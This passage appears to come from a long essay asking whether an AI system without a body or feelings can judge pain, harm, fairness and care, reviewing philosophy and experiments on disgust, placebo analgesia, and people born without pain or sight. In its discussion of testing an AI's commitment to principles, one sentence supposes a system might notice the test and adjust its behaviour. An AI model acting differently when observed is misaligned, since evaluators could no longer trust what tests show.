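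A simple learner would gradually lose this response, since the woman is not hit when the man is. Byrnes acknowledges difficulties with the mechanism but thinks they are solvable. He offers the account as a guide to the kind of circuit researchers should look for. Some of his evidence is introspective, such as his report that he feels proudest at the moment he imagines a friend being impressed.

The reaction in step 4 may be kind or cruel. A signal that someone is suffering can lead to pity, or to pleasure if that person is a rival, and a signal that someone is happy can lead to envy. Byrnes distinguishes this fast, involuntary signal from ordinary empathy, in which the signal is strong and lasts long enough for the observer to feel what the other person feels. He considers ordinary empathy prosocial, but adds that a person with compassion fatigue may shut the sufferer out.

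Byrnes's account is much more relevant to whether a system cares about something than to whether it understands it. In his model, the cortex learns what a punch is by predicting sensory input, and a reaction that depends on inborn circuits then attaches to the existing concept. A system without those circuits could have the concept without the reaction.

Reactions might still improve a person's knowledge by drawing her attention to cases she would otherwise overlook. They can also attach to the wrong thing. For example, goslings become attached to a prominent object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching. This is nearly always their mother, but if she is missing, they will follow a boot or a box.

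### Judging without empathy or sentience

The philosopher Jesse Prinz denies that people need empathy to make moral judgments. In *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?* (2011), he points out that people condemn wrongs against themselves and tax evasion, which has no obvious victim to empathize with. Empathy can also conflict with moral judgment. Someone may feel more for five patients who need organs than for one healthy person whose organs could save them, and still think it wrong to kill that person.

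Prinz's reply weakens any argument that making a moral judgment requires sharing the victim's pain. But it doesn't show that a system with no feelings could make moral judgments, because Prinz thinks they rest on emotions such as anger and guilt.

Other philosophers don't require feeling at all. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether an AI system without sentience could count as a person in John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls requires a person to have a sense of justice, which means understanding principles of justice, applying them, and acting from them rather than merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar regard understanding and applying principles as cognitive abilities, which researchers could test in a machine.

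It is harder to say that something acts from a principle if it feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that a committed citizen differs from an opportunist because she keeps to the principles when they no longer suit her. Feelings may sustain this commitment in people, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that training could give a machine an equally reliable disposition. Researchers could check whether a system behaves the same way in a simulated majority as in a minority, although it might notice the test and adjust. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also borrow Kant's point that people can't be certain of their own motives, so it would be unfair to demand proof of a machine's.

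They do not think current AI agents have the capacities Rawls requires. Their argument also depends partly on his rule that a political idea of the person should not depend on any disputed theory of mind. That rule may be a good reason to keep sentience out of the definition of a citizen, but it isn't evidence that a system without sentience understands pain. Justice is also a favourable concept for their case, because people teach so much of it in words.

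Two works they cite address understanding more directly. By their summary, Semler (2024) argues that AI systems may have moral concepts and moral understanding and may respond to moral reasons. Simonelli (2026) defends an inferentialist account, which ties understanding to the inferences a thinker can draw and would allow a system to understand concepts without sentience. On such an account, a system might understand the concept of pain if it can infer from "he is in pain" that someone has a reason to help him and that his sharp reply may be excusable. Knowing why pain is bad would then largely consist of drawing the right inferences. Atiq could answer that the system relies on other people's authority to draw them.

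Véliz disagrees more deeply with Howells-Whitaker and Lazar about caring. Véliz holds that a being that does not feel cannot value anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a settled tendency to give weight to other people's good can serve the same function as sentiment does in humans. They note that some philosophers even allow emotions without feelings, as the Stoics did when they identified an emotion with accepting a judgment about value. The man in the vest needs a system with this tendency, whether or not it feels anything. Véliz's view has more force on the separate question of whether the system would deserve praise for protecting him.

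Felt stakes seem necessary partly because people confuse the victim of a harm with whoever judges it. Harm requires a victim whose life can go worse, but that doesn't mean the judge must be vulnerable too. A vet can conclude from a dog's behaviour that a high-pitched alarm is distressing it, even though she can't hear the alarm. Véliz could reply that the vet knows what it is like to be bothered by a noise. The example therefore shows that a judge needn't share the victim's particular sensations, but leaves open whether a judge needs to have any sensations at all.

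### Pain, harm, fairness and care compared

Pain is the concept for which experience matters most. Someone who has been in pain knows the feeling and has a rough sense of how its intensity, its duration and the wish to escape it combine. Testimony can supply causes, symptoms, ratings and comparisons with other pains. Suppose surgeons introduce an implant that stops tremors but causes a faint, constant burning that patients rate at two out of ten. A judge that had learned to treat a two as trivial might approve the implant for lifelong use. Someone who has lain awake with a mild toothache would ask how the burning feels in the third month. People with chronic pain have described living with constant mild pain at length, so a system trained on text would make this mistake only if it failed to apply their accounts to the new implant.

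People who have felt pain can still be wrong about who else feels it. As late as the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic because they believed that babies hardly felt pain. Measurements of the babies' stress responses helped to change the practice.

A body helps most in judging harm when the loss is hard to see from outside. Suppose a surgeon replaces a patient's weak hand, which still has feeling, with a strong artificial one that has none. The patient's grip improves on every test. A judge that rated hands by what they can do would record a benefit and might overlook that the patient can no longer feel his daughter's hand when he holds it with the new one.

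Many harms involve no sensation, such as the theft of a patient's savings while he is in a coma, and a judge can recognize them from records. Imagination can also mislead a judge who has a body. Someone picturing life with an artificial hand may think of the shock of the first morning and overlook how routine it is by the fifth year. People who have lived with one can correct her in writing.

Fairness seems to depend least on feeling. On Rawls's view, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain it, the weight of a citizen's claim depends on her needs as a citizen, not on how intensely she wants something. A judge unmoved by the most passionate complaint might even have an advantage. Rules, precedents and arguments about fair shares are available in text.

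A text-only judge might not feel the hurt of being slighted. Suppose a clinic's software always calls patients from one housing estate last. It tells them to arrive later, so they wait no longer than anyone else, and they receive the same treatment. A judge that compared waiting times and results would find nothing unfair, but the patients notice the pattern and take it as an insult. A system that had read about segregated buses might see the resemblance, though nothing in the clinic's figures would prompt it to look. It is uncertain whether people's sensitivity to unfairness comes from an inborn reaction. In the Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes says he has no good answer yet to what kind of inborn reward would lead to a sense of fairness.

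A judge can recognize care without giving any, though people confuse knowing and caring more easily with this concept than with any other. Being looked after may teach someone the difference between being helped and being managed, but patients' memoirs and nurses' accounts also describe it. Suppose a man is relearning to dress himself after a stroke. A new powered glove could do up his buttons in seconds, but each morning his nurse leaves it in a drawer and sits with him for the ten minutes he needs. A judge that measured care by how quickly it ends a struggle would report neglect. Someone who has fought to regain a skill would probably recognize the nurse's patience as care, and so might a system that had read enough memoirs.

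If the nurse left the glove in the drawer so that she could look at her phone, the same ten minutes might well be neglect. To tell the two nurses apart, an observer has to notice whether the nurse watches the patient's hands and steps in when he tires. A system could learn to notice this reliably and still not care which nurse the patient had.

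## Experiments on whether people use their bodies to judge values

Someone who recognizes a nurse's patience as care may feel warmth, but the feeling could be a by-product of the judgment. Psychologists have investigated whether the body contributes to such judgments. They have asked people which words they experience inside the body, tried to change moral verdicts with foul smells and bitter drinks, and dulled people's pain to see whether this changes their response to someone else's.

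### Which words people feel inside the body

Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) collected the largest set of ratings in *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*. They recruited 3,500 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate 39,707 English words and two-word phrases, which include most of the words an average adult knows.

Participants saw one word at a time and rated how much they experienced it through each of six senses, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly). The senses were sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception, which was labeled "By sensations inside your body". In separate sessions, participants rated how much they experienced each word by acting with the mouth, head, hands, legs or torso. About 18 people rated each word on the senses. The researchers discarded lists from participants who gave odd answers to control words such as "honey".

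Vision had the highest average rating, 2.90, while interoception averaged 1.03. Interoception was the highest-rated of the six senses for 3,546 words, or about 9%, including "ulcer" and "empathy". These words still averaged 1.88 for vision, perhaps because people often see illness and distress in others.

In *Interoception* (2018), Connell, Lynott and Banks had already used an early version of the norms to study abstract words. They found that interoception ratings were higher for abstract words such as "serenity" than for concrete ones such as "rainy", although many theories treat abstract words as the furthest removed from the senses. Emotion words such as "fear" had especially high ratings. According to *Interoceptive strength data* (2017), the study's public data record, the ratings covered 32,229 words, including 547 emotion words with matched controls. Reggin, Muraki and Pexman note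 in *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge* (2021) that emotion words account for only some of the difference between abstract and concrete words.

*Perceptual and Interoceptive Strength Norms for 270 French Words* reports the same pattern on a smaller scale. Less concrete words had higher interoception ratings, although concreteness accounted for only about 13% of the variation.

Connell and her coauthors also looked at how quickly people can tell a real word from a made-up one. People tend to be faster when a word is strongly tied to at least one sense, and the researchers could predict performance better when they counted interoception as a sense. This suggests that inner sensation is part of what people know about words, but it doesn't show that people used their hearts or stomachs to do the task.

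Papers on these norms discuss only sample words, but some of those words are close in meaning to the four value concepts. *Abstract concepts* (Borghi, Shaki and Fischer, 2022) describes the nearest evidence for fairness, a study of 425 abstract Italian words by Villani and colleagues. Participants rated the words on 15 scales. Ratings on several scales tended to rise and fall together, and the researchers combined these scales into a measure of "inner grounding" that covers interoception, emotion, social life, awareness of one's own thinking, and mouth movements.

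| Value concept | Nearby word | How people rated it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain | ulcer | strongest inside the body | Lynott and colleagues |
| harm | danger (French) | strongest inside the body | *Perceptual and Interoceptive Strength Norms for 270 French Words* |
| harm | blister | strongest through touch | Lynott and colleagues |
| fairness | value (Italian) | very abstract, in a group without the high inner grounding of emotion words | Borghi and colleagues |
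| care | empathy | strongest inside the body | Lynott and colleagues |
| care | kindness (Italian) | high on inner grounding | Borghi and colleagues |

On this evidence, pain and care are closer to inner sensation than fairness is, and the results for harm are mixed. But some of the rated words are imperfect substitutes for these concepts. "Danger" names a threat, so what people feel inside may be fear rather than injury. "Empathy" names a feeling, whereas much of a nurse's care consists of lifting, washing and checking charts. Ratings of "care" would be ambiguous too, because the word can also mean worry or caution. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* deals with this kind of ambiguity by collecting ratings of words in context.

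The ratings record what people believe about their experience of a word. Someone who had never had an ulcer could rate "ulcer" high for inner sensation after reading about the condition, which is why researchers have also asked language models the same questions.

### Learning words and listening to the heart

Inner sensation might matter more when children first learn a word. Reggin, Muraki and Pexman examined 9,916 words, using earlier tests of the school grade at which most students know each word's meaning. Words with higher interoception ratings tended to be learned earlier, and this link was stronger for abstract words than for concrete ones. Words that appear in more varied contexts also tended to be learned earlier, whether abstract or concrete.

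This result fits a modest version of the data claim, in which bodily feeling makes some abstract words easier for children to learn. But it is a correlation across words, and adults may simply talk to small children about feelings more than about other abstract things. The researchers controlled for how common each word is, but they measured this from film and television subtitles, which may differ a good deal from what parents say at home. They also stress that much of the variation in when children learn words remains unexplained.

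Barca, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive grounding of conceptual knowledge*, tested whether people who sense their own bodies more accurately also classify words differently. Their analysis covered 38 Italian-speaking women and 40 words. Half of the words were concrete, such as "shop" and "cave". The researchers divided the abstract half into emotional words, such as "infancy", and philosophical ones, such as "destiny". For each word, participants moved a mouse to one of two buttons to indicate whether they experienced it inside their body or through the five senses.

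The women also counted their heartbeats silently, without taking their pulse, while a machine recorded the true number. A woman who counted 30 heartbeats when there were 40 was off by a quarter, so she scored 0.75 for that interval. The average score over four intervals was only 0.44.

As expected, participants usually classified abstract words as internal and concrete words as external. They departed from this pattern in 17% of responses to emotional words and 27% of responses to philosophical ones. On a separate 0-to-100 scale of inner sensation, emotional words averaged 57 and philosophical words 41, a large difference.

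But Barca and her coauthors mainly predicted that women with better heartbeat scores would classify abstract words, especially emotional ones, as internal more quickly and more often. The link between heartbeat scores and abstract words was not statistically significant. Better scores did go with more conventional answers for concrete words, although there is no clear reason why those answers would depend on the heart.

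The sample was small, and people can score well on heartbeat counting by guessing from what they believe their heart rate is, so the result doesn't rule out a link between sensing the body and using abstract concepts. It does suggest that people can know a word is associated with inner sensation even if they are poor at sensing what is happening inside their bodies. Participants were also asked directly about bodily sensation, so we can't tell whether they would have drawn on it unprompted.

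Barca and colleagues cite another experiment by Villani and her coauthors that comes closer to this question. Participants rated how difficult words were while monitoring their own heartbeat, which made abstract words seem harder relative to concrete ones. Monitoring the heartbeat may use a mental resource that people also need to process abstract words. That resource could be interoception, but it might also be inner speech, since people may count their heartbeats silently and many researchers think inner speech helps with abstract words.

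### Trying to change judgments through the body

In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported an experiment that seemed to show that the body takes part in understanding language. Participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from themselves. They answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as moving a hand towards themselves after reading that a friend had handed them a pen. Psychologists call this the action-sentence compatibility effect, and it became one of the best-known findings in favour of embodied theories of language.

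In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect*, Morey and colleagues (2022) tested one version of this effect. Preregistration means researchers publish their predictions and methods before collecting data, so they can't adjust them afterwards to fit the results. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero.

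Other evidence about action words doesn't rely on this effect. Lynott and colleagues cite an experiment that used magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. This made words such as "pick" easier to recognize relative to words such as "kick", and stimulating the leg area did the reverse. However, these differences in recognizing words for bodily movements are small and may have little to do with whether someone can tell a harmful restraint from a harmless one.

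Experiments on disgust test value judgments more directly. *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (Schnall et al., 2008) reports four experiments in which participants judged how wrong various acts were. The researchers used a bad smell, a filthy room, a memory or a film clip to make some participants feel disgusted. This disgust was unrelated to the acts, but it led to harsher judgments. In three of the experiments, the effect depended on how much attention participants said they paid to their own bodily sensations.

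In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined the published and unpublished experiments on whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher. They estimated an effect of 0.11 in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the disgusted group would judge more harshly than one from the comparison group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowered the estimate to −0.01.

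Tastes and smells had seemed to produce the largest effects. In a 2011 experiment with 57 participants, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz found that people judged acts more harshly after a bitter drink than after a sweet or neutral one. The result fitted Prinz's view that moral judgments rest on emotions. For *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (2020), Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with a total of 1,137 participants. The combined effects were smaller than in the original and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one further analysis, people judged acts more harshly after the bitter drink than after the neutral one, but not more harshly than after the sweet one.

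Even a robust effect would have given little support to the boundary claim, which requires that the body help people judge new cases correctly. The smell of a room is no evidence about whether a lie told last week was wrong, so someone who condemns the lie more severely because of a smelly bin nearby is judging it less well. The failed replications are also compatible with Prinz's view, because anger at the lie itself is different from disgust at the bin. They mainly show that unrelated bodily feelings influence moral judgments much less than psychologists once believed.

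### Dulling a person's own pain

Placebo analgesia is pain relief that people feel because they believe an inactive treatment is a painkiller. Researchers can use it to make someone less sensitive to pain for an hour or so and then test whether that person also responds less to other people's pain.

*Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation suggest that empathy for pain is grounded in self pain* (Rütgen et al., 2015) reports two experiments with a placebo painkiller. In the first, 102 participants took either the placebo or nothing. Both groups received electric shocks and saw signals indicating how painful a shock another person was getting. The placebo group gave lower ratings for the other person's pain and for their own discomfort at it. They also had less activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex, two brain regions that respond to people's own pain. In the second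 experiment, with 50 participants, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids removed the placebo's effect on people's own pain and on their empathy.

This is the best evidence here that dulling the body can change a judgment about someone else. But the effect may simply reflect how participants estimated the other person's pain. They saw only an abstract signal, so they had to rely partly on how the same kind of shock had felt to them. If a shock had just felt mild to them, they had good reason to think it felt mild to the other person too. If so, people use their own bodies to estimate another person's pain when they have little other information, and better information about that person would make up for the numbing.

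In the preregistered study *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) told participants that a gel on their right hand was a strong local anaesthetic and that a gel on their left hand had no active ingredient. Neither gel contained any drug. To make the story convincing, they secretly weakened the shocks to the right hand. They kept the 45 of 78 recruits who responded to the placebo and had usable data. On a scale from 0 to 8, shocks hurt these participants about 1.6 points less on the right hand than on the left, a large effect (*d* = 1.42).

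Participants then looked at photographs of everyday accidents to someone's right or left hand. They rated how painful the accident was for that person (a measure of cognitive empathy) and how unpleasant the photograph was to look at (a measure of affective empathy). If people use sensations in their own hands to judge an injured hand, they should have given lower ratings for right hands.

Participants didn't rate injuries to right hands as less painful or unpleasant than injuries to left hands. After the researchers subtracted ratings of similar scenes without an injury, the average pain rating was 5.42 for right hands and 5.38 for left hands (*d* = 0.03). For unpleasantness, the averages were 3.80 and 3.67 (*d* = 0.09). Both differences were tiny and opposite to the predicted direction. The researchers had planned the study to detect an effect of *d* = 0.40, based on the smaller effects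 in the earlier placebo work. They also calculated that the pain ratings were about eight times as likely if the gel had no hand-specific effect as if it reduced empathy for right hands. For unpleasantness, the ratio was about 14.

Comparing the two hands could miss a reduction in empathy that applied equally to both, so the researchers also compared the 45 participants with 38 people who had rated the same photographs online without a placebo. The two groups rated the injured person's pain similarly, but the placebo group found the pictures less unpleasant. This would be expected if dulling people's own pain reduced their affective empathy but not their cognitive empathy.

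This second comparison is much weaker evidence, because the researchers hadn't planned it and because one group was lying in a scanner after a long session of shocks while the other was sitting at a computer. The placebo group even found pictures without an injury less unpleasant, so the difference may have had little to do with pain. Other research that Hartmann and colleagues cite also suggests that the effect is broad. Placebo painkillers have reduced empathy for unpleasant touch, and real painkillers have reduced empathy for other people's pain and for their positive emotions.

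Hypnosis can also make a hand feel numb. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017) selected people who were easy to hypnotize and analysed the brain scans of 17 of them. An anaesthetist suggested to each participant that their right hand had become like a statue's, wrapped in bandages. Among participants with complete temperature data, heat then had to be about 1.3 degrees higher on average to cause pain. When participants were in their normal state, the insula, the amygdala and other regions responded more strongly to photographs of scalpels cutting hands than to photographs of unhurt hands. The researchers found no significant difference in the regions associated with pain when participants were under hypnosis.

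Rare but harmless pictures still produced strong responses under hypnosis, so the participants weren't just paying less attention to everything. But the researchers never asked the participants how much the injured people were suffering. Their only task was to press a button when they saw a left hand, and they made about as many errors under hypnosis as without it. Some said afterwards that the hands had upset them less under hypnosis. So the study suggests that the participants responded less emotionally to injury under hypnosis, but it provides no evidence about their verdicts.

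Helping is a more practical measure of caring. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (2022), another preregistered study, Hartmann and other colleagues compared 45 people who had taken a placebo painkiller with 45 controls. Participants could make a physical effort to reduce another person's pain. The placebo group put in less effort when they helped. They also chose to help less often, but only when their effort would bring the least relief.

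The pain studies offer some support for a human version of the caring claim, in which people do less for others when their own pain is dulled. They offer less support for the boundary claim, because participants who could see an injury still judged how painful it was about as well as anyone else. None of the studies tested fairness or harms that cause no pain.

### Why bodily activity doesn't show dependence

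Many more experiments show that people's bodies respond when they see someone hurt. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (Riečanský and Lamm, 2019) reviews evidence of such responses at every level from the spinal cord to the cortex. These responses suggest but do not prove that people understand another person's pain by reproducing it in themselves.

But a response can accompany a judgment without contributing to it. Riečanský and Lamm point out that most of the evidence is correlational and that some of the brain regions involved may respond to anything intense or striking. The reflex that pulls a limb away from pain becomes stronger when people see others in pain, but also when they see unpleasant pictures that show no pain. Some of the same brain activity even occurs in people born unable to feel pain.

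Numbers provide a useful comparison. Borghi and colleagues report that thinking about numbers typically activates the parts of the brain that control the hands, probably because people learn to count on their fingers. This activity may help people a little with arithmetic, but arithmetic doesn't depend on it, since people who lose their hands can still add and pocket calculators add correctly without a body.

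Evidence that changing the body changes a judgment is stronger, because it shows that the body has some causal influence. But many things can influence a judgment without being necessary for it. A tired examiner may mark essays more harshly, but tiredness isn't part of what makes an essay bad. To show that a concept depends on the body, researchers would have to remove the body's contribution and find that people then misapply the concept, even when they have good information and time to think.

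Researchers could dull bodily sensation in one group of nurses, then ask them and a comparison group to judge unfamiliar devices, such as the restraint vest, from detailed descriptions. Both groups could also answer some questions about dividing a pension fund. If the nurses with dulled sensation approved more harmful devices than the others did but judged the pension questions equally well, this would be good evidence that people need bodily responses to judge harm. It wouldn't show that a machine needs them, since a machine might reach the right verdicts in another way, as the calculator does.

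A failure to find an effect is also limited evidence. A placebo dulls pain only partly and briefly, so people may have enough sensation left to judge as they normally do. An emulated nurse running without a body would lose far more than the volunteers did, so their results are only a weak guide to how she would judge. The volunteers also kept their memories of past pain. These experiments can therefore test whether people need bodily responses when they judge, but not whether they could have acquired the concepts without a body.

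## People who lack pain, sight or emotional signals

The volunteers who took placebo painkillers had felt pain before, but a few people never have. In congenital insensitivity to pain, a genetic defect keeps the nerves from signalling injury, so people born with it have to learn what "pain" means from others. They are the closest real counterparts to the scientist in Atiq's argument who knows all about wounds but has never been hurt.

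Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* describes patients from northern Pakistan who feel no pain from falls or fires but can sense touch, heat, vibration and the position of their bodies. One boy entertained others by sticking knives in his arms, and died when he jumped off a roof. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) cites a woman who often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed the injury.

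### Judging a pain one has never had

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues asked such patients to judge other people's pain. The patients' answers depended on how the pain was presented. Their ratings of imaginary painful situations described in words did not differ from those of people who feel pain normally, and they were about as likely to see pain in a facial expression.

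When video clips showed a painful event but no grimace or cry, the patients gave significantly lower ratings than the other group. Their ratings also varied more from person to person, and their aversive reactions were weaker.

Riečanský and Lamm suggest that the patients probably learned by association which things are painful. For example, a girl who cannot feel pain still hears her brother scream when he touches a hot stove, and hears her parents talk about burns. A silent clip leaves out the words and faces she learned from, so she has to judge from the event alone how much it hurts.

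A language model learns about pain from what people write, without feeling it or seeing it happen. If the comparison with the patients holds, the model should judge pain well when a description mentions the suffering and badly when it gives only the physical facts. It should judge "he screamed when the nurse changed the dressing" much as people do. But if it has only the tension of a strap, the width of the webbing and the number of hours, its estimates should be too low on average and more erratic than people's. The restraint vest is such a case, because the man can't cry out with a breathing tube in and the vest leaves no bruise.

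There are two reasons to think a model would do better than the patients. First, the patients' own experience has misled them. Someone who has cut himself a hundred times and felt nothing has learned that cuts are trivial, and he has to set that aside when he watches someone else bleed. A model has no such experience to discount. Second, a model usually receives events that someone has already put into words, and the wording can include part of the judgment. For example, a writer who says that a strap "bit into" a shoulder has already indicated that it hurt.

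In other ways, the patients have an advantage over text-only models. They have spent their lives watching people get hurt and react, whereas a text-only model has only accounts of such scenes. The prediction is therefore most worth testing on systems that use sensor readings or camera images, and researchers can test it directly on vision-language models.

The study measured the patients against other observers, not against what the people in the clips felt. That fits the standard of correct generalization, but ordinary observers can be wrong too. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Comment peut-on comprendre une douleur que l’on a jamais éprouvée ?*, Danziger suggests that everyone is more or less insensitive to other people's pain without a visible injury or facial expression. He argues that treating chronic pain therefore takes an effort of imagination, and that denying the pain is more comfortable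 for the observer.

Some patients seem to make that effort successfully. Patients born without pain who scored higher on emotional empathy also saw more pain in faces and in the video clips, while controls showed no such link. One explanation is that people who feel pain can roughly estimate another person's pain without trying, while people who don't feel it can do so only if they care enough to think about the other person. If so, the caring claim and the boundary claim are less separate than they look, because an indifferent patient would also be less accurate. But causation could run the other way, with people who notice more suffering coming to describe themselves as more empathic.

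### Brain activity in people without pain

Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron followed this up with a brain-imaging study in 2009. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that 13 patients and 13 controls were scanned while they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. Danziger told Science News (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*) that his team had expected a huge difference between the groups. But the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex responded in both.

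A placebo painkiller had reduced activity in these regions in Rütgen's experiment. Many researchers had taken the regions' response to someone else's injury as a sign that observers replay their own pain. The patients have no pain to replay, so the activity must have another possible cause. Danziger and his coauthors suggest that it reflects how upsetting the sight is. The same regions respond to grief and social exclusion, both of which the patients may have experienced.

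The groups differed in other respects. Jarrett reports that greater activity in these regions accompanied greater bodily arousal in the controls but not in the patients. Only the patients' empathy scores rose with activity in midline brain areas that people use to take someone else's perspective. *Walking a fine line* (Newton, 2013) lists the ventromedial prefrontal cortex among these areas. Danziger told Science News that the patients' empathy was "far from automatic". He also cautioned that the scanner could not get a usable signal from the amygdala, where observers might still mirror pain.

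So the patients apparently reach similar conclusions through a more laborious process, which everyone has to use sometimes. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who was not involved in the study, asked how people empathize with a dog that has hurt its tail, or how a man understands menstrual pain.

Véliz's view of sympathy is consistent with these results, because she requires only that a person has suffered in some way and can extrapolate from it. Someone who can't feel physical pain but has been lonely or bereaved meets that condition, whereas a language model does not. The patients are therefore good evidence that a judge needn't have felt physical pain, but not that a judge needn't have felt anything.

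Gerrans notes that people born without pain are distressed by images of bodily damage but have no motivation to avoid painful things, often with disastrous results. A system might likewise learn to treat injuries to others as serious without comparable concern for its own parts.

### What people born blind know about appearance

Blindness from birth allows a broader test of what people can learn without one of the senses. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* traces the idea that concepts depend on imagery back to Aristotle, who claimed that people cannot think without mental images. People born blind are an obvious problem for this claim, since they talk like everyone else and acquire much the same knowledge of objects and events.

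Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny looked for the limits of that knowledge in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019). They asked 20 people born blind, and two sighted groups of 20 and 35, to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though imperfectly, on everything except colour. For example, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only sighted participants judged a bear to be bigger than a cow.

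Kim and her coauthors conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. A bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird. This reasoning can't reveal that an elephant is grey, because nothing else about elephants implies it. If blind people had mainly memorized what others told them, they should have known colour best, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words.

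A judge could work out much of what people know about pain in a similar way. For example, one who knows that a burn damages skin full of nerve endings can infer that it hurts. But the severity of an injury doesn't reliably predict how much it hurts. A paper cut stings a lot for its size, and surgeons can cut the bowel of a conscious patient without hurting him, although stretching it is very painful. A judge who reasoned only from the amount of damage would get these cases wrong. Medical books record them, so a reader can learn them one by one, but a new device might hurt much more or less than the damage suggests, in a way no one has recorded yet.

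Kim, Bedny and two colleagues later tested how people reason about unfamiliar things in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to give "yellow" as the colour of a banana. Yet they understood why things have the colours they do, and they reasoned about colour much as sighted people did, even for invented objects. Both groups expected two natural objects of the same kind to match in colour more often than two cars would, because a car's colour doesn't affect how it works.

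This counts against a strong form of the boundary claim, because people applied a concept to new cases as others would without ever having had the experience the concept seems to be about. Here, they had gaps in their knowledge of familiar facts but reasoned well about new objects.

But people don't always use the facts they know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* also describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but didn't use colour when they sorted the same items into groups. A system could have the same weakness with harm. It might state correctly, if asked, that a man who can't scratch an itch will suffer, but fail to use that fact when it reviews a ward's records.

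How much blind people's knowledge differs from sighted people's also depends on the subject. In the preregistered *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted participants shared much of their knowledge but differed in the details, especially for animals. Blind participants also mimed animals and large objects relatively less often, but not things they could handle. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagreed more about how similar two birds are than about how similar two places are. Sighted people in industrial societies tend to compare birds by their looks, while people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat, so the first group's judgments aren't obviously better than blind people's.

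*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes "remappable" properties, such as size and shape, from properties such as colour, which can't be learned through another sense. A blind child can learn the shape of a cup by running her hands over it. Even remappable properties can be learned this way only when the opportunity arises, and few people have the chance to feel the size and shape of a bear.

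Among value concepts, pain is like colour because people can sense it in only one way. Harm is more like size, which people can perceive in several ways. They can learn about harm through pain, but also by watching someone lose a job, a memory or the use of a hand. Someone who cannot feel pain should therefore have more trouble judging how strong a pain is than how serious a loss is. The comparison is imperfect, because sighted people rarely correct mistakes about colour, which seldom matter, whereas people complain loudly when others underestimate their pain.

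### Losing sensation after a spinal-cord injury

People born unable to feel pain or see have never had those experiences. People who injure their spinal cords as adults lose feeling they once had in part of the body, so they are more like an emulated nurse who runs without a body.

*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 paraplegic patients with 15 uninjured people. Participants saw pictures of a hand touched by either a syringe needle or a cotton swab, and pressed a key to classify each as painful or not. The patients took an average of 942 milliseconds to classify the painful pictures, while the uninjured people took 790. The two groups did not differ significantly on the harmless pictures.

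The patients also scored lower on an empathy questionnaire, averaging 55 against 68. The gap came from two of its four parts, those on taking another person's point of view and feeling compassion. The groups scored similarly on the part about becoming distressed at other people's misfortunes.

The study cannot show whether losing bodily sensation weakens empathy, because every patient had chronic pain and none of the controls did. Separating the effects of the injury from those of the pain would require a group of patients who had the injury but no pain. Galli and colleagues attribute much of the difference to pain. Patients who rated their pain as more unpleasant over a period going back eight months reported less compassion (a correlation of −0.62), although their ratings for the past week showed no reliable link.

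An earlier study by Guadagni and colleagues (2019) conflicts with this result. Its patients, who had injuries higher up the spine, scored better than controls at taking another person's perspective and did not differ significantly on the rest of the same questionnaire. The study didn't account for chronic pain. Galli and her coauthors think this may explain the conflict, but the samples are so small that the conflict could also be due to chance.

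If pain is responsible, the study weighs somewhat against the idea that suffering teaches people to care. The people with the most unpleasant pain reported the least compassion, perhaps because pain takes up attention that would otherwise go to others. The results also give little support to the boundary claim. Participants classified about 96% of the pictures correctly, so the patients were slower but seldom wrong. However, the pictures were very easy to classify and showed hands, which all the patients could still feel.

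### Early and late damage to the prefrontal cortex

People can also lose the use of emotional signals while their bodies still produce sensations. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes, helps people use emotion in making decisions. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that it does so by reviving bodily reactions to earlier outcomes, so that a bad option brings a sinking feeling. Adults who lose this region often keep their memory and intelligence but make ruinous choices.

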